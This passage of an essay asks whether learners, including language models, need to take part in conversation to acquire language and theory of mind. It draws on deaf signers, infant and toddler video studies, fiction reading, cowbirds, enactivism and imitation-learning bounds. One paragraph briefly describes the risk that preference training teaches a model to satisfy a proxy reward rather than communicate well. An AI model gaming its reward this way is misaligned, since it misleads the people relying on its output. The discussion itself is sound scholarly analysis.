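A selectivity score of 0 means the region responds as much to social stories as to stories about thoughts, and 100 means it responds no more to social stories than to physical ones. Native signers averaged 55 and delayed signers 26. Richardson and colleagues take this as a sign that delayed language slows the development of theory of mind itself, because the delayed signers' responses resembled those of younger children. But only eight delayed signers had usable scans, and selectivity didn't correlate with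 the children's test scores. Among adults, selectivity didn't differ by the age at which they were first exposed to sign language.

The low scores probably reflect a real delay in reasoning about beliefs, not just trouble with the wording of the tests. They don't show a general social deficit. Children can also score low despite having had responsive care, which weakens the second premise of the deprivation argument. Institution-raised children may do badly on false-belief tasks partly because so few people talked to them.

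### When language comes late or never

Many late signers eventually pass false-belief tests. *The development of theory of mind in deaf children* (Russell, Hosie and colleagues, 1998) reports on deaf children aged 4 to 16, nearly all from hearing families. According to Peterson and Siegal, 17% passed at around age 6, 10% at around 10 and 60% at around 15.

There are more extreme cases in Nicaragua. Deaf people there had mostly lived apart from one another until a school in Managua brought many of them together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The pupils created a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language, and younger pupils learned it from them. Other deaf Nicaraguans encountered the language only as adults, or not at all.

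Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, gave the thought-bubble pictures to 22 signers in a town on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast. Ten of the 11 who had started to learn the language between the ages of 5 and 10 passed, compared with four of the 11 who had started between 12 and 33. The number of years they had been signing did not predict success. Morgan and Kegl conclude that going without language until after about age ten can cause a lasting deficit. The cut-off is not absolute, since one of the late learners who passed had started at 29.

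The same people watched and retold a silent cartoon about a man tempted to keep some banknotes that a rich woman has dropped. Fluent signers mentioned eight mental states. Early learners mentioned an average of 6.6 of these and late learners 5.6, which is not a significant difference. The people who had failed the picture test tended to leave out that the woman does not know she has lost the money, and that a beggar later takes it without the man's knowledge. They could talk about wanting, doubting and deciding, but seldom mentioned that someone was unaware of something. This suggests a narrow gap, which is harder to attribute to the test because nobody asked them about beliefs.

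Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared the pupils who had created the language with those who learned it from them. According to Scientific American, participants completed a picture story about a boy whose toy had been moved while he was out of the room. The older group had been signing with one another for many years, but their version of the language had few words for mental states, and they did worse than the younger signers. Over the next two years they picked up more of these words and their performance improved, though not to a perfect score.

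The most isolated group are homesigners, deaf people who have never learned a conventional language and communicate using gestures they made up themselves. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35. All four had families, friends and neighbours, and showed no signs of social impairment, but their relatives only partly shared their gestures.

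The experimenters taught the task by having people go through it first. Each participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and found that those cookies were ceramic. A newcomer then arrived, and the participant earned a little money for correctly predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. A second task used a matchbox with a key inside. All four homesigners failed both tasks. In the cookie task, they predicted that the newcomer would take the two real cookies, as if the newcomer already knew about the fakes. But all four passed the photograph task and could say what another person saw from the other side of a card.

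Decades of watching and dealing with people were evidently not enough for these four homesigners to pass. But Gagne and Coppola also tested eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, and only four passed the cookie task and three the matchbox task. If homesigners had the same even chance of passing the cookie task, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four failed it. The hearing adults' results also suggest that schooling, or practice with odd games set by strangers, contributes to success. The six signers from the group that created the language did no better than the hearing adults: three passed the cookie task and one the matchbox task. Five of the six had taken this test about ten years earlier and had not improved since, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Pyers and Senghas reported.

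### Teaching children to talk about beliefs

Language ability and false-belief understanding are correlated in hearing children too. In 2007 Milligan, Astington and Dack combined 104 studies of children under seven and found a moderate to strong relationship, which remained after they allowed for age. Early language predicted later false-belief scores better than early false-belief scores predicted later language. These correlations could still have some other cause, so training experiments are more informative.

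Many of these experiments concern sentences in which a clause follows a verb such as "think" or "say". "Sally thinks that the cookie is in the drawer" can be true even if the cookie is somewhere else. Mastering this form gives a child a way to represent a false statement as somebody's belief. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes research in which deaf children's vocabulary and grasp of such sentences both predicted their scores, even on false-belief tasks that used hardly any words.

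In 2003 Hale and Tager-Flusberg trained preschoolers who had failed false-belief tasks. Children who practised sentences reporting what someone had said got better at the tasks, although the training did not cover beliefs. Children who practised relative clauses, another complicated grammatical form, did not improve. Both groups talked with an adult during training, so conversation alone was not enough.

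Lohmann and Tomasello, also in 2003, showed three-year-olds objects that looked like something else. Some children talked with the experimenter about what each object seemed to be and what it really was, while others heard sentences with "think" and "know" but had no such discussion. Both groups improved at understanding beliefs. Children who had both kinds of training improved most, and those who saw the objects with almost no language did not improve.

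Training helps deaf children as well. Meristo and Surian describe a study by Wellman and Peterson of 43 deaf children aged 5 to 13 with hearing parents, some of whom took a six-week programme that used thought bubbles to teach them about beliefs. The trained children's scores on false-belief tasks rose from 1.15 to 2.08 out of 3, while the control groups' scores hardly changed. Deaf college students also improved after four sessions of discussing what story characters were thinking, and the benefit lasted at least a month. A comparison group who discussed physical events did not improve. A few weeks of teaching or discussion about what people think can therefore make up for some of what years of ordinary life did not provide. It is less clear how much this helps outside the tests. Another programme, for deaf adolescents, improved ratings of their social and emotional functioning but not their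 scores on theory-of-mind tasks.

### Language or conversation

These findings fit two explanations. One is that words like "think", and the sentences they appear in, give a child the means to represent a false belief. The other is that a child gets the concept from conversation, by finding out that other people disagree with them, misunderstand them or don't know things the child knows.

The Nicaraguan signers are the best evidence for the language explanation. Those who created the language had years of conversation but few words for beliefs, and they did badly on false-belief tests until they learned more of these words. The sentence training also supports this explanation. But grammar can't fully explain the results. Woolfe and colleagues note that hearing three-year-olds cope with "He pretends that his puppy is outside" but fail with "He thinks that his puppy is outside", although the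 two sentences have the same structure.

Woolfe's matched groups support the conversation explanation, because the children had similar sign language scores but very different false-belief scores. However, the language test did not cover sentences with "think", so the late signers may have been weaker on the relevant form. A study by Meristo and colleagues of deaf children in Estonia also supports this explanation. It included two groups of children who had signed with their parents from birth. Those at schools that taught in both sign and speech scored 6.59 out of 8 on theory-of-mind tasks, as high as hearing children. Those at schools that taught through speech alone scored 4.46. This suggests that an early start with language was not enough without people to sign with during the school day, although the two kinds of school may have taken in different children to begin with.

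The two explanations are hard to separate because conversation is also how children learn language. Yu, Stanzione and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational–Communicative Experience and Theory of Mind*, tested 210 deaf and hard-of-hearing children aged 5 to 9, of whom 59 were learning only spoken English, 97 only sign and 54 both. Theory of mind was better among speakers who had used advanced hearing devices for longer and among signers who had a signing deaf parent. In every group, language competence statistically accounted for the link between conversational experience and theory of mind. Conversation may therefore help mostly by building language, in which case a learner who could get language some other way might not need conversation.

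A learner that had vast amounts of language but had never taken part in a conversation would show which of the two supplies the concepts needed to understand beliefs. A base model is closer to such a learner than any child is. If language supplies the concepts, the learner should pass false-belief tasks, and should improve as it reads more text about what people think and know. If conversation supplies them, the learner should keep making mistakes about beliefs however much it reads, but still answer correctly about out-of-date photographs. Passing false-belief tasks would show only literal theory of mind, however. Functional theory of mind might still require conversation, since a learner could know that Maxi is mistaken and still fail to tell him in time.

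The conversation explanation also has two versions. Conversation may matter because it exposes children to talk about minds, in which case overhearing or reading other people's conversations might work just as well. Or it may matter because the child says something and gets an answer. Studies of deaf children cannot separate these versions, because late signers in hearing families can neither follow the talk around them nor join in.

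## What can be learned by watching, overhearing and reading

Unlike late signers, hearing children can follow talk they take no part in, such as overheard adult conversation, television and recordings. How much they learn this way depends on their age and on what they are learning.

### Live teachers and recorded ones

In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) gave nine-month-old American babies twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys. A control group had the same sessions in English. At nine months, babies are losing the ability to tell apart speech sounds that their own language does not use. After the sessions, the researchers tested whether the babies noticed when one Mandarin consonant changed to a similar one. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would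 give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

Two more groups heard Mandarin in recordings of the same speakers with the same books and toys. One group watched video, and the other heard only the sound. Neither group did significantly better than the babies who had heard only English, although the recordings exposed them to more Mandarin than the live sessions did, about 50,000 syllables on average compared with 33,000.

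Like the babbling experiment, this result favours live, responsive speech, but it doesn't show that the babies had to take part. They paid less attention to the recordings, averaging 2.8 out of 5 for the video and 1.5 for the sound alone, compared with 3.5 for the live speakers. Attention can't be the whole explanation, since the video group paid more attention than the sound-only group but learned no more. The groups were also small, and only 10 of the 16 babies in the live Mandarin group finished. If the restless ones dropped out, those who remained may have been unusually good learners.

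Babies learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes studies in which 8- to 10-month-olds regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and 12-month-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home.

Roseberry (2011), in *Blicking through video chats*, separated responsiveness from physical presence. The journal version, *Skype Me!* (Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff, 2014), reports on 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. An experimenter taught them invented verbs, such as "meeping" for an unfamiliar turning action. She taught some toddlers in person and some over video chat, and the rest watched a recording of her video chat with another child. The toddlers taught over video chat learned the verbs as well as those taught in person, and far better than those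 who watched the recording.

This is close to the replay comparison that Schilbach proposed, and it is the best evidence here that responsiveness itself helps. One weakness is that the recording showed only the experimenter's side of a conversation with another child, which may have been confusing as well as unresponsive for the toddler watching. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* explains that she had warmed up the other children by using their names and playing with them.

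*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) found a different result with 176 toddlers and a harder task. An adult looked into an opaque bucket and said "Here's a modi!" while another unfamiliar object sat in plain view in a transparent bin. To learn the word, a child had to work out that she meant the hidden object she was looking at. The adult was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or followed a fixed script. The children then had four chances to pick out the modi from two objects, so guessing would give an average of 2 correct answers.

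| How the adult taught the word | 24-month-olds | 30-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| In person, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In person, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On video, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On video, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

The 30-month-olds learned from an adult in the room whether or not she responded to them, but did not reliably learn from either kind of video. Among the 24-month-olds, only those with a responsive adult in the room did better than chance, but the differences between conditions were not significant. Having the adult in the room therefore mattered more than whether she responded, at least for the older children.

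Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Roseberry's toddlers heard each verb 12 times and took the test on a screen, whereas Troseth's had to apply a word from a screen to a real object in front of them. Toddlers may struggle with video partly because they don't understand that what happens on a screen relates to the room they are in. If so, experiments with video exaggerate how much toddlers miss by not taking part.

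### How the video deficit changes with age

Young children learn less, on average, from video than from face-to-face teaching, a gap researchers call the video deficit. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 results from 59 reports on children up to the age of six and found an average deficit of about half a standard deviation. If a child taught by video scored at the 50th percentile, a comparable child taught in person would score at the 69th, according to Sparks (2020), in *How Can Video Lessons Affect Learning for the Youngest Students?* The true deficit may be smaller, because Strouse and Samson found signs that studies showing a deficit were more likely to be published.

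The deficit was larger in tasks where children had to find a hidden object, which again suggests trouble connecting the screen with the room. After age three, the deficit fell to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Live video was no better than recorded video, which counts against the view that children learn less from video because it doesn't respond to them. However, Strouse told Sparks that in the early studies of live video the person on screen often could not see or answer the child, and that "the jury is still out on video chat".

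Older children seem to manage well without a responsive teacher. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* found that children gained as much from a video in which the reader asks questions and pauses as if listening to the answers as they did from video chat or a live reading. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, a review covering ages 3 to 11, found that children can learn specific words from video, usually about as many as from shared reading or the radio. Adults may even learn better alone, since *I'm Doing Better on My Own* reports that company hindered their vocabulary learning.

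Experience may account for some of this change. A four-year-old has had thousands of conversations and knows what a question is and what people usually mean when they look at something. Watching may be enough only for a learner who has already interacted with others.

### Overheard speech

Most research on video compares teaching a child in person with showing the child a recording of a teacher. Overhearing a conversation is more natural, because the speakers respond to each other and the child can observe both. Troseth and colleagues cite experiments in which toddlers learned new words by listening to two people talk, even when the conversation was on video.

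In some communities, babies depend heavily on overheard speech. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied Tseltal Maya families in southern Mexico, where mothers carry their babies on their backs for most of the day. An earlier study of Tseltal children under three estimated that people spoke to them for under four minutes an hour, while they could hear speech addressed to others for 21 minutes an hour. When adults do speak to babies, they often just tell them to go to sleep or not to cry.

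Researchers showed 21 babies, about 11 months old on average, pairs of pictures while their mothers named one of the two. For all eight pairs of common nouns, the babies looked longer at a picture when their mothers named it than when they named the other one. They scored about as well as American babies of the same age. This alone does not prove that they learned the words by overhearing, since a few minutes an hour of speech addressed to them might be enough.

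A second experiment therefore used greeting terms that adults never address to babies. The correct term depends on the sex and relative age of the people greeting each other. The babies saw two faces, for example an old woman and a young man, and heard their mothers greet one of them. Eleven of the 15 babies with complete data looked more at the face that matched the greeting, but the average effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Another analysis, which used more of the data, found a clear effect. That result is probably less certain than it appears, because the analysis counted looking time in 20-millisecond slices, and neighbouring slices usually belong to the same look.

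If the finding holds up, these babies had started to learn a social convention from exposure alone, since they were learning which words go with which people before anyone had greeted them that way. However, Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that no study has found that children who can overhear more speech at home go on to learn more words, although many have found this for speech addressed to the child. Tseltal babies have company all day and become conversational partners once they can walk and talk, so their case shows that interaction in words can start late, but not that children can do without it.

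### A boy who heard language mainly from television

*Language learning with restricted input* (Sachs, Bard and Johnson, 1981) describes a child who came much closer to learning from exposure alone. He and his younger brother could hear, but their parents were deaf. Their mother, who did almost all the childcare, neither spoke nor signed to them. The older boy had heard language on television and briefly at nursery school. At three years and nine months, his speech was behind for his age and he put sentences together in odd ways. The younger boy did not speak at 20 months.

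Both boys recovered after the researchers intervened. The older boy's odd constructions had disappeared by the time he was four years and two months old. His speech and school performance were later normal, though he still had some weak areas on language tests. His brother learned to speak normally, with the older boy as a model.

*What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* uses the older boy, under the name Jim, to argue that "mere exposure" is not enough to learn a language. The case supports this only weakly, because Jim did learn to talk before the intervention, and lack of response is not the only difference between television and conversation. People on television mostly talk about things that aren't in the room with the viewer, and they don't simplify their speech for a three-year-old. A person who talks with a child talks about things around them and uses simpler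 speech. They also respond in ways that Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, count as feedback, such as asking what the child meant.

Jim's quick recovery is perhaps more informative. He improved within months of getting the missing experience, whereas many of the Romanian adoptees still had social problems after 20 years in good homes. His deficit passes the test of repair, and at nearly four he was evidently not too old to catch up. But his deficit was in grammar, and some other abilities that interaction builds may be harder to recover.

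### Reading fiction

Reading is the human activity most like a language model's pretraining, and fiction is full of people who want things, hide things and misunderstand one another. In *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (2013), Kidd and Castano reported that reading a short literary passage improved people's performance on tests such as judging emotions from photographs of eyes, compared with reading popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing.

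Other researchers could not reproduce this. Panero and colleagues (2016), in *Does Reading a Single Passage of Literary Fiction Really Improve Theory of Mind?*, pooled data on 792 people from three research groups and found no benefit. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Eight failed to replicate, including one of Kidd and Castano's.

Averaged over many studies, reading fiction seems to improve social cognition slightly. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018), in *Fiction Reading Has a Small Positive Impact on Social Cognition*, combined 14 experiments and found an advantage of about 0.15 standard deviations over reading non-fiction or not reading. At that size, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other group about 54% of the time. Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates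 of Reading Fiction*, found a similar effect of 0.14 in experiments covering a wider range of mental abilities. They also found a correlation of 0.16 between these abilities and how much fiction people read over their lives, but people who are already good with words or curious about others may read more fiction.

All these readers already had ordinary social lives, and could use their own experience of feelings like embarrassment or jealousy to make sense of the characters. The effect may have been small because they had little left to learn from a short passage. Results from such readers can't show whether a beginner could learn about people from text alone, whatever the size of the effect.

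### Cowbirds and the use of a signal

Researchers can control a songbird's social contact from an early age, which they cannot do with a child. Kuhl and colleagues point out that white-crowned sparrows reject another species' song when they hear it on tape but learn it from a live bird. Yet young zebra finches do learn from a recording if they can press a key to play it, which gives them some control over what they hear but no social partner.

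The song of brown-headed cowbirds is harder to explain as learning by exposure, because males learn part of it from females, which don't sing. Meredith West and Andrew King kept young males with females and away from adult males. In *Epigenesis of Cowbird Song* (1983), they reported that the males' songs came to differ according to which population the females belonged to.

In *Female Visual Displays Affect the Development of Male Song in the Cowbird* (1988), West and King identified a likely mechanism by which females shape male song. A female occasionally responds to a song with a quick wing movement. When the researchers played recordings to other females, songs that had drawn this response were more likely to make them adopt a mating posture. The males apparently try out songs and keep the ones that females react to. A young male could not learn from a recording of the finished song which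 of his own attempts was working.

A male cowbird needs more than an attractive song to court successfully, however. In *Enriching Cowbird Song by Social Deprivation* (1980), West and King found that females responded more strongly to the songs of males reared without other males than to those of normally reared males. But when such males joined an established group, the resident males attacked them for singing that way. A male in a normal group learns when he can sing his best song without being attacked.

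White, King and West (2002), in *Facultative Development of Courtship and Communication in Juvenile Male Cowbirds*, found a similar mismatch in young males raised in aviaries without adult males. Females responded strongly to recordings of their songs, but the males seldom sang to females and rarely exchanged songs with other males. Testing only the recordings would have missed these differences in how the males used their songs.

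Having the right signal and using it at the right moment are therefore separate abilities, and a test of one can miss a failure in the other. Similarly, a learner can have either literal or functional theory of mind without the other.

The cowbird evidence does not show whether using a signal well requires taking part in exchanges. Males raised without adult males had no experienced males to practise against or to watch, so their problems could come from missing exposure rather than missing practice. Written records of other people's exchanges offer more than a tape of birdsong because they contain evidence about when to say something as well as what to say, and a model might learn both.

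## Why taking part might be necessary

Researchers in linguistics, psychology, philosophy and robotics have each given a different reason to doubt that a record of other people's conversations, however full, can teach everything that taking part in them does. Each reason points to a different fault in a learner that has only read.

### What writers leave out

Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions*, begin by dividing a child's task of working out what people mean into two skills, using terms from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Intention reading is working out what a speaker is trying to do by saying something, and pattern finding is generalising from one utterance to others. A child who hears "bear gone" when a stuffed animal disappears can guess from the situation alone what the whole phrase is about. When the child later hears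 "ball gone" as a ball disappears, the two phrases together suggest what each word contributes.

Such guesses may be only partly right. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish two-year-old who had heard adults say "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") when they parted at the day-care centre. At home, the toddler began saying it before leaving the room to fetch a toy. The child had understood that the phrase was a farewell, but not that it was about the weekend. Children refine guesses like this by using phrases in many situations and finding out which uses work.

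The argument goes from children to models in three steps:

1. Speakers leave part of what they mean out of their words.
2. Listeners fill it in from the situation and from what the speaker is probably trying to achieve.
3. Pretraining supplies the words without the situation or the speaker's aims, so a model will do badly wherever understanding depends on them.

Suppose a colleague mentions that the lab door was locked when she arrived this morning. She implies that it usually isn't, since otherwise she would have no reason to mention it. A listener couldn't infer this from her words and general knowledge about doors alone. Beuls and Van Eecke think models struggle with inferences like this because they train on utterances without any information about why people produced them.

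Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, defend the opposite view, though not as a direct reply. They argue that a large enough model can become good at predicting text only by learning about whatever produced the text, including people and their reasons. An untrained model cannot work out what a speaker implies, but it acquires this ability from exposure to language. They also say that models learn about causes, which researchers had thought impossible from passive observation. The locked door example arguably supports them, because someone who writes about a locked door often goes on to explain what was odd about it, and a model that has missed the implication will predict the next sentence badly.

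Part of Beuls and Van Eecke's argument is also out of date. They attributed models' poor logical reasoning, among other weaknesses, to the lack of situated interaction, but models now reason far better without having had anything like a child's conversations.

Another weakness is that the third step combines two things a model lacks. The first is the situation, which a learner could get by watching. The toddler could have worked out what "goed weekend" means by noticing that adults only say it on Fridays. Beuls and Van Eecke accept that cameras and other sensors could in principle record such situations, although no comprehensive collection exists. The second thing a model lacks is the chance to try out a guess and see how people react, and only this requires taking part.

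They are more doubtful about replacing people's reactions with a reward, as preference training does. They compare this to a shop that judges how busy it is by how often the entrance door opens. If the manager starts paying staff for each opening, the staff may keep customers out so they can open and close the door faster. A model trained on a stand-in for successful communication may likewise learn to satisfy the stand-in instead.

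If Beuls and Van Eecke are right, a learner from text should be weakest on what people seldom write down, such as what both speakers can see or take for granted. Either video or interaction with a partner should help. More text should help only if the missing evidence is rare in writing rather than absent from it.

### Having one's own view contradicted

Infants and apes seem to pass some tests of understanding false beliefs, but only older children pass the classic Maxi task. In *How children come to understand false beliefs*, Tomasello (2018) argues that theories about a child learning alone cannot explain this. In his view, children construct an understanding of belief by coordinating with other people whose perspectives sometimes conflict with their own.

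The 2023 review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* argues that to pass a task that uses no words, an infant or an ape only has to track another individual's state of mind, which apes evolved to do in order to compete. In the classic task, a child has to keep in mind Maxi's view, their own view and the way things really are, and see how the three relate. Children practise this when a partner disagrees with them. If a girl says there is juice in the fridge and her brother says he has just finished it, she has to recognise that they both mean the same juice and that one of them is wrong.

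The review disputes that performance follows the U-shape described by Tomasello's theory, in which infants do well, three-year-olds do worse and four-year-olds do well again. The theory's explanation for the dip is that children are just beginning to think in terms of an objective view that belongs to nobody in particular. If the pattern doesn't exist, one of the main reasons for believing in this transition disappears.

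Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) object to another part of the theory in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*. Tomasello claims that at about three, children become full "second persons", partners who address others and are addressed by them. Moll and colleagues argue that even infants relate to people in this way. If they are right, interaction matters earlier in life, so their objection doesn't support the view that children could do without it.

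Rival accounts in which other people simply teach children about minds are a bigger threat to the argument. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith have compared reading minds to reading print, since each generation teaches both skills to the next. The philosopher Daniel Hutto holds that children learn to explain what people do through stories about characters who act for reasons. If either account is right, a language model is well placed to learn about minds, because it has read more stories and explanations of people's behaviour than any child has heard.

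Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, think Hutto's account is incomplete. A child who only memorised stories could not cope with a real situation that differed from all of them. The child must also extract general principles about how beliefs, desires and actions fit together, which brings Hutto close to the theories he meant to replace. This criticism is not a problem for language models, because pretraining is very good at extracting general patterns from examples. But Hutto does not claim that reading alone would be enough, because on his account children also discuss with someone what the characters know, feel or want.

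The evidence from children does not settle whether taking part is necessary. Teaching children about beliefs helped in the training studies, but an adult did the teaching, often in conversation. Overgaard and Michael cite research on siblings as evidence that interaction helps children to understand belief. Siblings often contradict each other, but a child with siblings also hears a lot of talk about who wants what and who knows what, and could learn from it by listening.

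In one sense, a model meets constant disagreement during pretraining, since the next word is often not the one it predicted. But this is very different from the girl's disagreement with her brother, because the right word comes without any sign that somebody else saw the same thing and came to a different view. The training text describes many such disagreements, but the model takes part in none of them.

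If Tomasello is right, a learner from text should be good at describing two characters' conflicting beliefs (literal theory of mind) but bad at noticing that its own picture of a situation differs from that of the person it is talking to (functional theory of mind). Reading more stories would not help much with this weakness, but practice with partners who disagree with the learner would. If people instead learn about minds from teaching and stories, both abilities should improve as the learner reads more.

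### Interaction as part of understanding

Beuls, Van Eecke and Tomasello all treat interaction as a way to acquire an ability that a person can then use alone. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) make a stronger claim in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* They distinguish three roles that interaction can play in understanding others: it can be part of the context, enable the understanding, or be a constituent of it, meaning one of the processes that make up the understanding as it happens. They argue that interaction sometimes plays the third role and can even replace processes inside an individual's head.

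The idea depends on an earlier claim in *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) that an interaction can become partly autonomous, meaning that it partly sustains itself. For example, two people who meet in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side, even though neither wants the interaction to continue and neither produces the pattern alone.

De Jaegher and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment by Auvray and colleagues, which Overgaard and Michael describe. Two blindfolded people each use a computer mouse to move a sensor along the same virtual line. Each feels a tap on the finger when their sensor meets the other person's sensor, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that copies the other person's movements at a fixed distance. The participants have to click whenever they think they have met the other person, and neither knows about the shadows.

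Most clicks come when the two sensors are in contact. Yet in any single encounter, people are as likely to click on the shadow as on the sensor, so they evidently can't tell the two apart. They succeed because the sensors touch each other more often than they touch shadows. When two sensors touch, both people feel a tap and tend to go back over the spot, which keeps them together. A person who touches a shadow also goes back, but the other person has felt nothing and moves on. De Jaegher and colleagues conclude that the interaction produced a result that neither individual could have produced alone.

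Overgaard and Michael reply that the interaction enabled participants to answer correctly but wasn't part of anyone's judgement. Each participant probably followed a simple rule, such as "if it moves, it's the other person", and the interaction gave them more chances to apply it to the right object. Overgaard and Michael imagine giving people an electric shock whenever they stray from the other person's sensor. Most clicks would again be correct, but nobody would say the shocks were part of how the participants understood each other. This seems a good reply to the argument from this experiment, although Overgaard and Michael accept that interaction might be part of social cognition in other cases.

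Everyday life also counts against any general claim that understanding requires interaction. Film audiences can tell what the people on screen are feeling. Most children over five pass false-belief tasks as onlookers, although younger children do better when the task involves them. In a heated discussion, a bystander may notice that one person is sad when the other is too caught up to see it. In *Enactivism is not interactionism*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2013) complain that other researchers have attributed to them a radical "interactionism" they do not hold, so some of these objections may be aimed at a cruder view than theirs.

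Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply the same tradition, enactivism, to language models. They hold that language is something people do together, and that no collection of text can capture it completely. An utterance is always incomplete, because it responds to somebody and leaves something for them to respond to. Much of what people do in conversation, such as pausing, hesitating or changing their tone, leaves little trace in writing. Apart from the limits of the training text, they argue that a model has no body and nothing at stake, whereas a person who says the wrong thing may be embarrassed or hurt. In their view, the simplest real use of language looks more like playing with a baby who can't yet talk than like producing fluent sentences.

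They illustrate the problem with an April 2023 ChatGPT conversation in which each answer made sense on its own, but the later ones took no account of what had come before. This is weak evidence about today's models, but their main argument doesn't depend on such mistakes. They would deny that a model was a participant in the human sense even if it always took the earlier conversation into account.

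The constitutive view gives no reason by itself to expect a gap from *training* on text. On De Jaegher and colleagues' definition, the interaction has to take place at the same time as the understanding it is part of. The people in the experiment found each other without having trained together. A model trained only on text is also in an interaction as soon as somebody talks to it, because its replies affect what that person says next. Birhane and McGann require a body and a stake, which excludes the model, but this would also exclude a model trained on millions of live conversations. If they are right, interactive training would not close the gap.

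The claim also becomes impossible to test if someone defines social cognition so that only living participants have it, because then no behaviour by a machine would count as evidence. Overgaard and Michael warn of a similar move, in which interacting with someone counts as social cognition by definition. Researchers can, however, test whether a learner from text understands an exchange less well when it takes part than when it reads the same exchange as an onlooker.

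### Errors that lead to more errors

The remaining argument comes from research on teaching machines by demonstration. A driver who records their own driving will mostly record the road as it looks from the middle of the lane. A program that learns from the recordings will sometimes drift towards the edge, where the view of the road is one that rarely appears in them. It is then more likely to make another mistake and drift further. In conversation, a model's odd reply at the third turn may puzzle the user, and the fourth turn then starts from a situation that is rare in the training text.

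Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps and each step can cost at most 1. The learner chooses differently from the expert at a rate of e per step, measured in situations that the expert got into. Then the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

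extra cost ≤ T²e

In a task of T steps, the limit on the learner's extra error grows with T² because the learner has T chances to slip, and each slip may spoil up to T steps. The limit can't be lower for imitation in general, because in some tasks the extra error does grow with T².

The limit is different if e is the error rate in situations that the *learner* gets into:

extra cost ≤ uTe

Here u is the most harm that one mistake can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If mistakes are easy to recover from, u is a small constant. To achieve a low error rate of this kind, Ross and colleagues devised a procedure called DAgger. The learner acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on all the examples collected so far, and the process repeats. The expert thus shows the learner how to recover from the mistakes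 it tends to make. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train programs to drive in one video game and to play another, Super Mario Bros. These programs did better than those trained with earlier methods.

For a conversation of 20 turns with an error rate of 1%, the limit for passive imitation is 20² × 0.01 = 4. With correction, it is 20 × 0.01 × u = 0.2u. Doubling the conversation to 40 turns quadruples the first limit to 16 but only doubles the second, to 0.4u, if u stays the same. But if a single slip can ruin the whole conversation, u is as large as T, the number of turns, and correction does not lower the limit.

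These figures are worst cases. Ross and colleagues also give a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a simple prediction task, where the learner sees the correct previous item in training but has to rely on its own previous output afterwards. With the same 20 steps and 1% error rate, the formula gives about 1.9 mistakes, more than nine times the 0.2 expected if errors did not spread, but less than half the worst-case limit.

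The driving example overstates the weakness of learning from text, because people in written conversations do make mistakes. A model's training text includes many misunderstandings that people went on to sort out, although their mistakes may not resemble the model's own.

### When imitation is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that passive imitation can do much better than the classic limit suggests. The classic reasoning multiplies the error rate per step by the number of steps to get the chance of a slip anywhere in the sequence. The paper instead bounds that chance directly. Until its first slip, the learner faces the same situations the expert would have faced, so no errors have built up. If training keeps the chance of any slip in a 20-turn conversation down to 1%, the learner loses at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 turns on average relative to the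 expert, even if a slip ruins all 20.

Their main result for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward available, n is the number of recorded demonstrations and N is the number of different ways of behaving that the learner chooses between. If each turn is worth up to 1, then R equals T, so the limit grows in proportion to the length of the conversation and not to its square. Foster and colleagues also prove that live correction cannot improve on this in general.

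The result depends on several conditions, and language models clearly meet only some of them:

| Condition | Does pretraining on conversations meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training penalises the learner more, the less likely it thought the expert's actual choice was | Yes, this is how models learn to predict the next token |
| The learner uses the same parameters at every step | Yes |
| The expert's behaviour is among those the learner can represent, using what it can see | Doubtful, because speakers know things that the text leaves out |
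| The expert always acts the same way in the same situation, or no single choice affects the outcome much | People vary, and how much one remark matters depends on the conversation |

If the last condition fails, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the length. But in that case live correction can't do better in general either, so the failure alone is not a reason to prefer interaction.

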